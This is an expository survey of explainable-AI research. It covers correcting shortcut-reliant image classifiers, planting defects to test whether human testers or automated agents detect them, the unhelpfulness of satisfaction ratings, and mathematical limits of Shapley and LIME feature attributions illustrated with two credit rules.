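Each reading is +1 if it points to infection and −1 if it points to a healthy leaf. The program calls a leaf infected if the score is above zero. In the training data, the gel reading is always right, and the spots reading is right for 80% of infected leaves and 80% of healthy ones. To keep the arithmetic short, training minimises the average squared difference between the score and the correct answer, which is +1 for an infected leaf and −1 for a healthy one. Without a correction, the best weights are a = 0 for the spots and b = 1 for the gel, so the program ignores the leaf.

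The gradient of this score with respect to the gel reading is simply b, so the penalty is λ × b². Minimising the error plus the penalty gives

b = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + λ) and a = 0.6 × (1 − b)

| Penalty λ | Weight of gel | Weight of spots | Accuracy, gel as in training | Accuracy, gel reading random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 100% | 50% |
| 5.76 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 80% | 80% |

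With the strongest penalty, accuracy on familiar leaves falls from 100% to 80%, because the program no longer uses the gel to classify leaves it couldn't classify otherwise. The program has still improved, since accuracy on leaves where the gel is uninformative rises from 50% to 80%.

The weaker penalty changes the explanation without changing any decisions. It halves the gel's weight, and a feature attribution based on the weights would now give the spots more than a third of the credit. But the gel still has the larger weight, so it still determines every decision. The spots determine the decisions only when λ is above about 1.07.

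Counterexamples can have the same effect. If the training data also include one copy of each leaf with a random gel reading, the best weights are about 0.49 for the spots and 0.35 for the gel, so the spots determine the classification.

### What the correction did to the leaf classifier

The plant scientist looked at the network's predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers applied this judgment by making a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf, and retrained the network from the same starting weights. The new heat maps highlighted only leaf tissue. For infected leaves, they often highlighted individual spots, which the first network had barely used.

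The table compares the networks before and after correction. The leaf figures are balanced accuracies.

| Test images | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperspectral leaf images | 99% | 95% |
| The same, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| The same, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour leaf images | 89% | 87% |
| PASCAL photographs of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs | 78% | 73% |

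On the original leaf images, the correction lowered accuracy by four points. As in the worked example, the gel still helped in classifying these images, so a network that stopped using it would likely lose some accuracy. The researchers had no leaf images without this shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform one. When that background was the average of whole images, the original network did no better than chance, while the corrected one was right 82% of the time.

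These edited images are an imperfect substitute for leaves in a field. A uniform background is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could have confused the original network. The corrected network was ahead with both backgrounds, but by 32 points with one and only 6 with the other.

The evidence from the PASCAL photographs is weaker. Only the horse pictures had a source tag, and the uncorrected classifier relied on the tag. After the correction, the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy fell by five points. The researchers don't report accuracy on untagged horse pictures, so the scores don't show whether the classifier became better at recognising horses or just got worse.

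The network for ordinary colour images also lost accuracy. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but could not get it to ignore the background completely. The correction probably fell short because colour images lack the light outside the visible range, which the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used, so the leaf provided less evidence to replace the gel.

The type of model can also limit what a correction achieves. Teso and Kersting used small coloured images that fitted two different rules, so the labels could not show which rule was right. Corrections steered one classifier clearly towards the chosen rule but had little effect on another, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

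### Which corrections came from people

Only the leaf study used an expert's judgement, a single decision that the researchers applied to every image. They describe the interaction as simulated. For the clothes and the PASCAL photographs, they simulated the user entirely and assumed the corrections were correct and complete. The results therefore show what a model can do with perfect feedback.

Real feedback is less reliable, as Pesenti and colleagues found with the blurred faces. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when users are not experts, but did not test this. The plant scientist's rule avoided much of the problem because a leaf is easy to tell from gel and nobody had to judge each image separately. Such a rule would be harder to write for a medical scan, where the irrelevant region may differ from patient to patient.

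The number of corrections needed can depend on how they are distributed across training batches. On a set of small coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed masks for about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. When they included some examples with masks in every training batch, masks for 50 examples were enough.

They also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It trains one model, automatically masks the features that model relied on most, and trains a second model with a penalty for using them. Repeating this produces several models that rely on different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as one trained on clean digits. Some later models used the squares again, so it still matters which model the expert chooses.

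Schramowski and colleagues also tested whether people care about wrong reasons when the answers are right. They told 106 people the correct rule for classifying tiny black-and-white images and showed them a simulated model whose accuracy rose to 100%. People's trust that the model had learned the rule grew as its accuracy improved, but not when its explanations came to show a wrong rule. The participants knew the right rule in advance, so the result is little evidence of whether testers notice a shortcut they do not suspect.

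### Whether a better heat map means better behaviour

The researchers had no gel-free images to test on, so they chose the strength of their penalty by looking at the heat maps. This is risky because the penalty acts on gradients, which Grad-CAM also uses to build its heat maps, so training could improve the maps more than the classifier's decisions. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) says that current methods of this kind train on an unreliable signal because they do not make explanations robust to slight changes in the input.

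In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested directly whether the decisions change too. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the type of garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Because the researchers had made the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment and could give the models precise corrections.

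They compared two kinds of methods. One changes the training images, for example by adding a copy of each image with everything except the garment blanked out. The other adjusts the model's explanations, either by penalising importance assigned to areas outside the garment, as Ross and colleagues did, or by rewarding heat maps that match the garment's outline.

Training on garment-only copies changed behaviour the most, raising accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. When the researchers tested the models on the garment alone or the shortcut alone, they confirmed that models trained on the copies relied more on the garment, most clearly when the shortcut was a square or a strongly matching background. The methods that act on the explanation raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, but they moved up to 14 points more of the heat map's weight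 onto the garment. None of the methods dealt well with the tint, which also covered the garment.

The researchers also checked whether the heat maps were faithful. They altered the pixels that a map ranked as most important and, separately, those it ranked as least important, and compared how soon the model changed its answer. In one case, they combined all the methods to correct a network that relied on the coloured square. The network became more accurate on images with random shortcuts and relied more on the garment. Its heat maps looked better but became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the heat maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. Although the square was a bad reason for the network's answers, the old heat maps had correctly shown that the network relied on it.

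These gains are modest compared with the jump from 55% to about 96% on the handwritten digits. The form of the penalty may explain part of the difference. Ross and colleagues penalised the network's sensitivity to the square, while Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the share of importance outside the garment. A network can reduce that share by becoming more sensitive to the garment, without becoming less sensitive to the square. Dembinsky and colleagues' penalty was also sometimes a hundred times smaller than the main loss. They considered it strong enough because the explanations had stopped changing much, but explanations don't reliably show whether decisions have changed. A different penalty might therefore work better. The study does show that a developer needs to test the corrected model on images where the shortcut is missing or misleading.

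### Striking out whole concepts

Masks can only mark the parts of an image that a model should ignore. A bird expert might want the model to ignore habitat wherever it appears. Concept bottleneck models allow this kind of correction. They first score an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest", and then combine these scores into an answer. A user can read the list of concepts and remove the ones that should not matter.

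Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science graduate students to do this. In one task, the models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on images that mostly showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. One of the two models represented its 100 to 200 concepts as image patches, and the other used about 10 to 30 concepts described in words.

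| Worst-group accuracy on birds | Patch model | Word model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts struck out | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Struck out, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Struck out, then retraining with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Striking out concepts helped the patch model a little but made the word model much worse, probably because it had few useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back through other concepts. For example, the retrained word model relied on "water" and "bamboo" instead of "lake" and "forest".

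CBDebug, the researchers' own method, uses the struck-out concepts to change the training data. It first scores every training image for these concepts and gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. To find these images, it trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If the classifier gives an image's pair a probability q of being shuffled, the image gets the weight q ÷ (1 − q), which is 4 for an unusual pair with q = 0.8 and 0.25 for a typical pair with q = 0.2. Finally, CBDebug adds struck-out concepts to images that fit the pattern, such as bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. It keeps the label the same, as CAIPI does.

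An older method, ProtoPDebug, instead penalises the patch model for responding to the struck-out patches. Worst-group accuracy with this method was 71.6%, no better than the original model's. This fits Dembinsky and colleagues' finding that changing the training data alters behaviour more than penalising the explanation does. However, the CBDebug result for the word model is uncertain, because its standard deviation across the six sessions was 16 points.

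The students agreed on 98% of the patches in the bird task but only 51% of the concepts expressed in words. Patches may have been easier to judge because the students could see whether a patch showed the bird or the background. The students also knew what they were looking for, since their instructions explained shortcuts and gave the example of wolves in snow.

Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, instead of the students to judge each concept from its name. This let them try CBDebug on a larger task, classifying people's hair as blonde or dark when gender was the shortcut. Accuracy for the worst-served combination of gender and hair colour rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, so a developer who compared only the averages would have kept the original model.

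## Image classifiers with planted defects that testers tried to find

The gel under the sugar-beet leaves was a real defect that researchers happened to notice, and nobody knows how many others like it testers have overlooked. Researchers can study how often testers miss such defects by planting one in a model, checking that the model has it, giving testers the model's explanations and seeing whether they find it. They also need a sound model for comparison, because a tester who rejects every model will reject the faulty one too.

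A shortcut is easy to plant. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the recordings labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech. The classifier's score for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Birds against the sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which explanations reveal which defects. They sorted defects by where they arise:

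- In the training data: a shortcut, or images with the wrong label.
- In the model: weights accidentally reset to random values, as a coding error might do.
- In the test input: images of a kind the model never saw in training.

To plant the shortcut, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the shortcut, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. It named the animal paired with that background in training 97% of the time.

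They knew the network used the background, so an ideal heat map would show the background bright and the animal dark. They compared this ideal with maps from 15 feature attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. For a second comparison, they adjusted the ideal map based on how each method coloured the same background without an animal. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and the two that had scored lowest in the first comparison scored highest. The second standard is generous because it partly compares a method with itself, but by either standard most of the maps highlighted the background.

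The heat maps were much less useful for the other defects. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a wrongly labelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. When they reset a network's upper layers, one family of methods produced nearly the same maps as before, which fits a mathematical proof about those methods. When they gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits, the maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothes.

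### What the testers based their judgement on

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the predicted breed and a heat map from one of three methods. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model with the shortcut had learned to associate each breed with a particular background, such as pugs with a highway and beagles with a canyon.

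| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model with the shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With two of the methods, the testers leaned towards rejecting the faulty model, though their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they couldn't tell the two models apart, and their average rating was slightly higher for the faulty model, at 3.1 against 2.8.

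The testers rejected the other faulty models much more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely mentioned the heat maps. The model with the shortcut presumably got most breeds right, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones, so the testers had few wrong answers to alert them. Most did say that its heat maps highlighted something other than what they expected, but many weren't sure that this was a reason to keep the model off the market.

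Adebayo and colleagues point out that the choice of task may have encouraged people to rely on the labels. Someone who knows dogs can see that a pug is not a beagle. A tester who can't judge the answers might pay more attention to the heat maps, but would also know less about what the maps should highlight.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In 2020 the researchers could check whether the heat map highlighted the shortcut because they knew where it was. An engineer testing a real model usually has no such knowledge to check against. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

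Researchers planted three shortcuts in models for knee X-rays, dog photographs and hand X-rays that show a child's stage of development. Two of them, a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes, were easy to see. The third was a slight blur of the background. In the hand X-rays, the shortcut always appeared with the "pre-puberty" class.

To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they took images that the model did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and every class.

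They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps from four feature attribution methods. The second, concept activation, uses images the tester has collected to show a concept, such as X-rays with a tag. It measures how strongly the network's internal representation of that concept affects its prediction of a class. The third ranks the training images by how much each influenced the model's prediction on a test image.

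The researchers made three comparisons of the heat maps, using the same similarity score as before. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| What the researchers compared | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model's map of an image with the shortcut, and the ideal map (should be high) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of images without the shortcut (should be low) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
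| Faulty and sound models' maps of images with the shortcut (should be low) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that a tester who looked at a tagged X-ray would probably see the tag highlighted, while even a tester who suspected the blur would not see it. The second row covers a tester who has only clean images. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the other model's. But the tester has only one of the two models and nothing to compare its maps with.

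The third row covers false alarms, which may be the most damaging result. The sound model ignored the tag, yet its heat maps often highlighted it. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared the sound model's maps with the ideal map for the faulty model. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the model that did rely on the tag. A tester who saw the tag highlighted in one of those photographs would have learned almost nothing about which model produced the map.

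Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would check, the results for faulty and sound models looked alike, so the method can find the tag only if someone thinks to test for it. A variant that proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments picked out the tag in only 25% of the examples.

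The ranking of training images had the same limitation. Given a tagged X-ray, it put other tagged X-rays near the top, but only a tester who already suspected the tag would choose that X-ray and know how to interpret the result. A common check on such rankings is the share of top images that belong to the right class, and this share was higher in the faulty models.

In the user study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

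| Median rating, 1 to 5 | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. With heat maps, people went from recommending it to being undecided, whether or not they had been warned. This helped somewhat, but a developer who collected these ratings would probably still have released the model. The training images made people undecided about everything.

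### What explanations can confirm

These results seem to conflict with many successes. Delzer and Bender note that audits using explanations have repeatedly found hard-to-spot faults in highly accurate models. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted shortcuts in chest X-rays and found that some explanation methods could detect them.

Much of the conflict disappears if testers use explanations to check a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this for visible shortcuts. The tester should take an image that contains the suspected shortcut and ask for the explanation of the class associated with it. For the horse photographs, that would mean a picture with a copyright tag and the explanation for "horse". A heat map of an untagged picture, or of the score for "cat", could easily fail to show the problem.

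Because of the false alarms, a tester who sees a bright tag should still check whether it affects the model's output. The researchers' method of confirming the planted defects would work here too. The tester can paste the tag onto pictures of cats and count how many the model then classifies as horses. This measures what the model does, and it needs no explanation method once someone suspects the tag.

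Testers need a reason to suspect a defect, and looking at many explanations together can help them find one. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that search a whole dataset for images with unusual explanations. A shortcut that appears in every image of a class might not stand out as unusual, but it could still form a group of its own. Schramowski and colleagues found the gel this way. It was in every image, so they did not need to know which images to examine.

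### Programs that look for the shortcut themselves

The image experiments are now several years old, and newer research has found a better way to deal with unknown shortcuts by having an AI agent propose and test the suspicions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built such an agent and tried it on 130 image models with planted defects. Each model recognised an object but gave it a lower score when some other attribute was missing, such as a beach behind a bird.

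The agent guesses which attribute affects the model's scores, generates or edits images to test the guess, and records the results. When it reaches a conclusion, it makes one new set of images that should score high and another that should score low. If the two sets don't score differently, it revises its guess. It first concluded that one teddy-bear detector responded to classrooms and similar settings. Among the new images, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the agent changed its answer. It usually needed two to four rounds.

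The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler methods, though not by a huge margin. A language model judged the agent's description closer to the truth in about 60% of comparisons for strong defects. The agent found both attributes in four of five models that required two at once, but in only one of five where either attribute was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

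The agent also found unplanted dependencies in widely used models. YOLOv8, a model for detecting objects on the road, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is worrying in software for self-driving cars because pedestrians also cross the road elsewhere.

The planted defects were simpler than most real ones, because the researchers attached a fixed rule to a working detector instead of training the fault into it. The agent also did worse on unlikely dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons on men, perhaps because its language model associated aprons more with women. But that model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and a current one would probably do better.

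A study of audio classifiers suggests that automatic searches can also avoid false alarms. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a search on classifiers trained on recordings with five planted shortcuts, four of which the classifiers learned. The search clearly identified three of the four, but reported the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It did not flag any models that had not learned a shortcut.

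So the 2022 finding no longer holds for unknown shortcuts in general, but it may still hold for faults that are hard to put into words. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) deals with shortcuts linked to demographic groups, where the visual cues may differ between images. Its method finds patterns in where these cues appear, but the tester must already know which sensitive attribute to examine.

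The evidence that people have become better at judging explanations is weaker. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people rated explanations that showed which concepts an AI had picked up from a scene. They didn't seem to notice when the AI had tied a concept to a particular background, and they sometimes rated such explanations higher.

People may do better when they can change the model and see what happens. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), testers could turn components of an image model up or down. Every tester corrected the prediction in both tasks, one involving misleading text in an image and the other a gender bias. One tester fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong. The tasks were evidently too easy to show how much the tool helped. Correcting one prediction also falls far short of repairing a model, as the word corrections in the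 previous decade's text classifiers showed.

### Empty explanations that people like

Many studies of explanations ask people whether they are satisfied instead of testing whether they can detect defects. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish useful explanations from what they call "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but tell the reader nothing new.

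In their earlier chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), after the program recommended a move, some people read "This move is the most advantageous", which they could take for granted. Others read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", from which they could learn what to look for next time. The researchers call the second kind actionable, using the word slightly more broadly than usual, since the explanation only has to help readers do a task themselves.

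*Beyond Satisfaction* reports an experiment in which 189 Americans chose the best age for invented people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got placebic explanations and a third got actionable ones. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 brings the most in the long run. The actionable one was that this person will live long, so it pays to wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

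| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read placebic ones. They also made smaller errors than people given no explanation, though that difference was not quite significant. They did earn significantly larger bonuses than people given no explanation; the bonus fell by a quarter for each year they were off. People given placebic explanations did no better than people given none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the program that provided them.

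The ratings were somewhat informative. The researchers also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases, and people who did well in the test tended to say yes. But the answers were more closely related to people's test performance than to the kind of explanation they had received, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

This experiment can't show how many faults a tester with placebic explanations would miss, because nobody in it was looking for a defect, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the recommended ages were always right. The closest evidence on that question is in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, though the planted fault was extreme. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy looked impressive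 on the screen, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The extra information in that study was accurate but did not explain how the model decided. People who saw all of it were the most satisfied with the explanation, rating it 34.2 on average, compared with 26.4 in the other groups. They were also less likely to notice a problem with race or gender than the 28 people who saw almost nothing, 12 of whom noticed one. None of the 83 participants worked out the model's rule.

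### What to ask testers instead

If users had only been asked whether they liked the explanations, the empty pension advice would have passed, and the bar-exam display would have scored highest in the version where the discrimination was well hidden. A developer guided by those scores might add more charts and make the fault harder to find.

One alternative is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people tried this with explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People's ratings of the explanations matched their success at predicting the model only when the explanations were fully correct, but testers most need reliable ratings when explanations are flawed. Fewer people could predict the model well when the explanations were less correct. Even with fully correct explanations, only some people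 did much better than chance, and some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Prediction also wouldn't show whether testers can recognise a fault as a fault. A developer can check that by planting a shortcut in a copy of the model and giving testers both versions without saying which is which. If they approve the faulty copy about as often as the sound one, their approval of the real model is little evidence that it has no similar fault. To see whether a new kind of explanation helps, the developer can count how many more testers reject the faulty copy and how many now reject the sound one by mistake.

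## Two credit rules that receive the same explanation

In the studies of planted defects, testers often overlooked information in the explanations. Even a reader who overlooks nothing may not be able to tell from an explanation which rule a system follows. Suppose a loan applicant has two marks on file, a missed payment and a short credit history. One lender follows rule A and refuses people who have both marks. Another follows rule B and refuses people who have either. Both refuse this applicant and explain the refusal with the same feature attribution method. The applicant receives two identical explanations, which give the missed payment and the short history a score of 0.5 each.

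Both lenders have done the calculation correctly. But clearing one mark could get the applicant a loan from the first lender but not from the second, and the scores don't show which lender is which. A tester would have the same problem. If the lender's policy was rule A and a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the model would follow rule B, and the explanation of this refusal would be the same as if the code were correct.

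### How each mark comes to score 0.5

The scores are Shapley values, an idea from game theory that SHAP applies to models. The calculation starts from a baseline, here an applicant with neither mark. It then adds the marks one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The effect of a mark can depend on which one came first, so the calculation averages over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

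φ(i) is the score of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and it is always ½ when there are two features.

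If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the outputs are:

| Marks on file | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 1 |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under rule A, adding the missed payment first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0.5. Under rule B, adding it first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so the average is again 0.5. The short history also averages 0.5 under both rules.

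The applicant needs only the number for adding a mark second to find out whether clearing that mark would help, because clearing it undoes that step. This number is 1 under rule A and 0 under rule B, but the average does not show it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. An absent feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score doesn't fall. These are sensible rules for dividing an output among features, but none of them concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something.

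### The same refusal against other baselines

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this proof leaves open how to value a set of features when the others are missing, and that the choice affects the result. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the reference is typically the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline input. The table shows the same refusal explained with three different baselines. The last averages over all applicants, assuming that 10% have a missed payment, 40% have a short history and the two are unrelated.

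| Baseline | Rule A: missed payment, short history | Rule B: missed payment, short history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant with neither mark | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Applicant with a missed payment only | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.27 |

In the second row, both marks score zero under rule B because that lender would refuse the baseline applicant too. In the third row, the missed payment scores almost twice as much as the short history under rule A. Clearing either mark would have the same effect, so the scores differ only because missed payments are rarer.

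With the average baseline, a reader can tell the two rules in this table apart, but only if they know what the lender's other applicants are like. Rule A would also produce two scores of 0.27 if the marks were equally common and 46% of the lender's applicants had both.

### LIME's straight line

In LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the simple model fitted to the altered copies is a linear formula. The method chooses the formula that makes this sum as small as possible:

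Σ weight of copy · (model's output − formula's output)²

LIME gives more weight to copies that are more like the original. Suppose each cleared mark halves the weight, so the original has weight 1, each copy with one mark has weight ½ and the copy with no marks has weight ¼. The best formula then gives each mark a score of 0.67 under rule A and 0.33 under rule B, whereas the first Shapley calculation gave the same scores under both rules.

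How well it does so depends on the weighting. If each cleared mark multiplies the weight by w, the scores are 1 ÷ (1 + w) under rule A and w ÷ (1 + w) under rule B. With equal weights (w = 1), every score is 0.5 again. With w = 0.1, the scores are 0.91 under rule A and 0.09 under rule B, close to the true effect of clearing one mark. These scores would be useful to the applicant under rule A. Under rule B, however, both marks would seem to hardly matter, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

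Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's usual weights as a rule of thumb and work out the weights that would reproduce Shapley values. With those weights, the formula must exactly match the model's output for the original and for the copy with every feature removed. If there are two interchangeable marks, a linear formula that gives 0 with both removed and 1 with both present must assign 0.5 to each.

### Why better scores would not solve the problem

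Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is worse in realistic models than in a simple two-question rule. Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

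The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave in any of the ways the user wants to distinguish within that range, and to follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

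Someone might use a score to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a higher income would help or hurt. The worst-case share of "help" models they recognise and the worst-case share of "hurt" models they recognise add up to at most 100%, which is the total they would get by tossing a coin.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the applicant but give income the same score. Suppose both use only income, and both give an applicant who earns $40,000 an output of 0.5. Around $40,000, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. Because the method is complete, income scores 0.5 minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the models' outputs for incomes far from $40,000 shifts that average without changing their outputs near $40,000. If the average is 0.3 in both models, income scores 0.2 in both, although a pay rise would help the applicant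 under one and hurt under the other. Linearity extends the argument to applications with many features, because the score for income stays the same when the model ignores the others.

This is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images.

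### What a reader has to know about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reader can rule out after seeing an explanation. The reader starts with a set of models that the lender might be using. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the number of patterns of decisions that the remaining models can produce on other cases. In the credit example, the reader starts with rules A and B. Both fit the refusal and the two scores of 0.5, so the explanation rules out neither.

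Decision trees reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the result for them depends on how many questions are allowed in a row. If there is no limit, SHAP scores are uninformative, because a tree can put each of any finite number of other applicants in its own tiny compartment and decide each case arbitrarily without changing the first applicant's scores. A tree limited to K questions in a row has at most 2^K compartments. With enough applicants, there are too few compartments to separate them all, and the scores start to restrict the tree's possible decisions.

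Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains uninformative for unlimited trees after any finite number of explained cases. This holds even for models that only add up separate effects of each feature, where SHAP recovers each effect correctly. The explanation is then faithful to the case it explains but guarantees nothing about the next one. The result doesn't apply to counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest possible ones, but practical search methods can't guarantee that.

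This standard is strict because an explanation must let the reader rule out models with certainty. Someone who sees the same odd feature at the top of 500 explanations still has good reason to investigate, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging. For high-stakes uses, they advise telling the reader how simple the model is along with the explanation. They also consider informativeness a minimum, since an explanation can rule something out without answering the reader's question.

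### When methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always try several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

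Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a news article classifier, they looked at the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. The methods agreed more on tables with few features. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP ranked segments of a picture very similarly (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

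The researchers also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. People chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is dangerous for a tester, because the less plausible explanation may be the one that reveals a shortcut.

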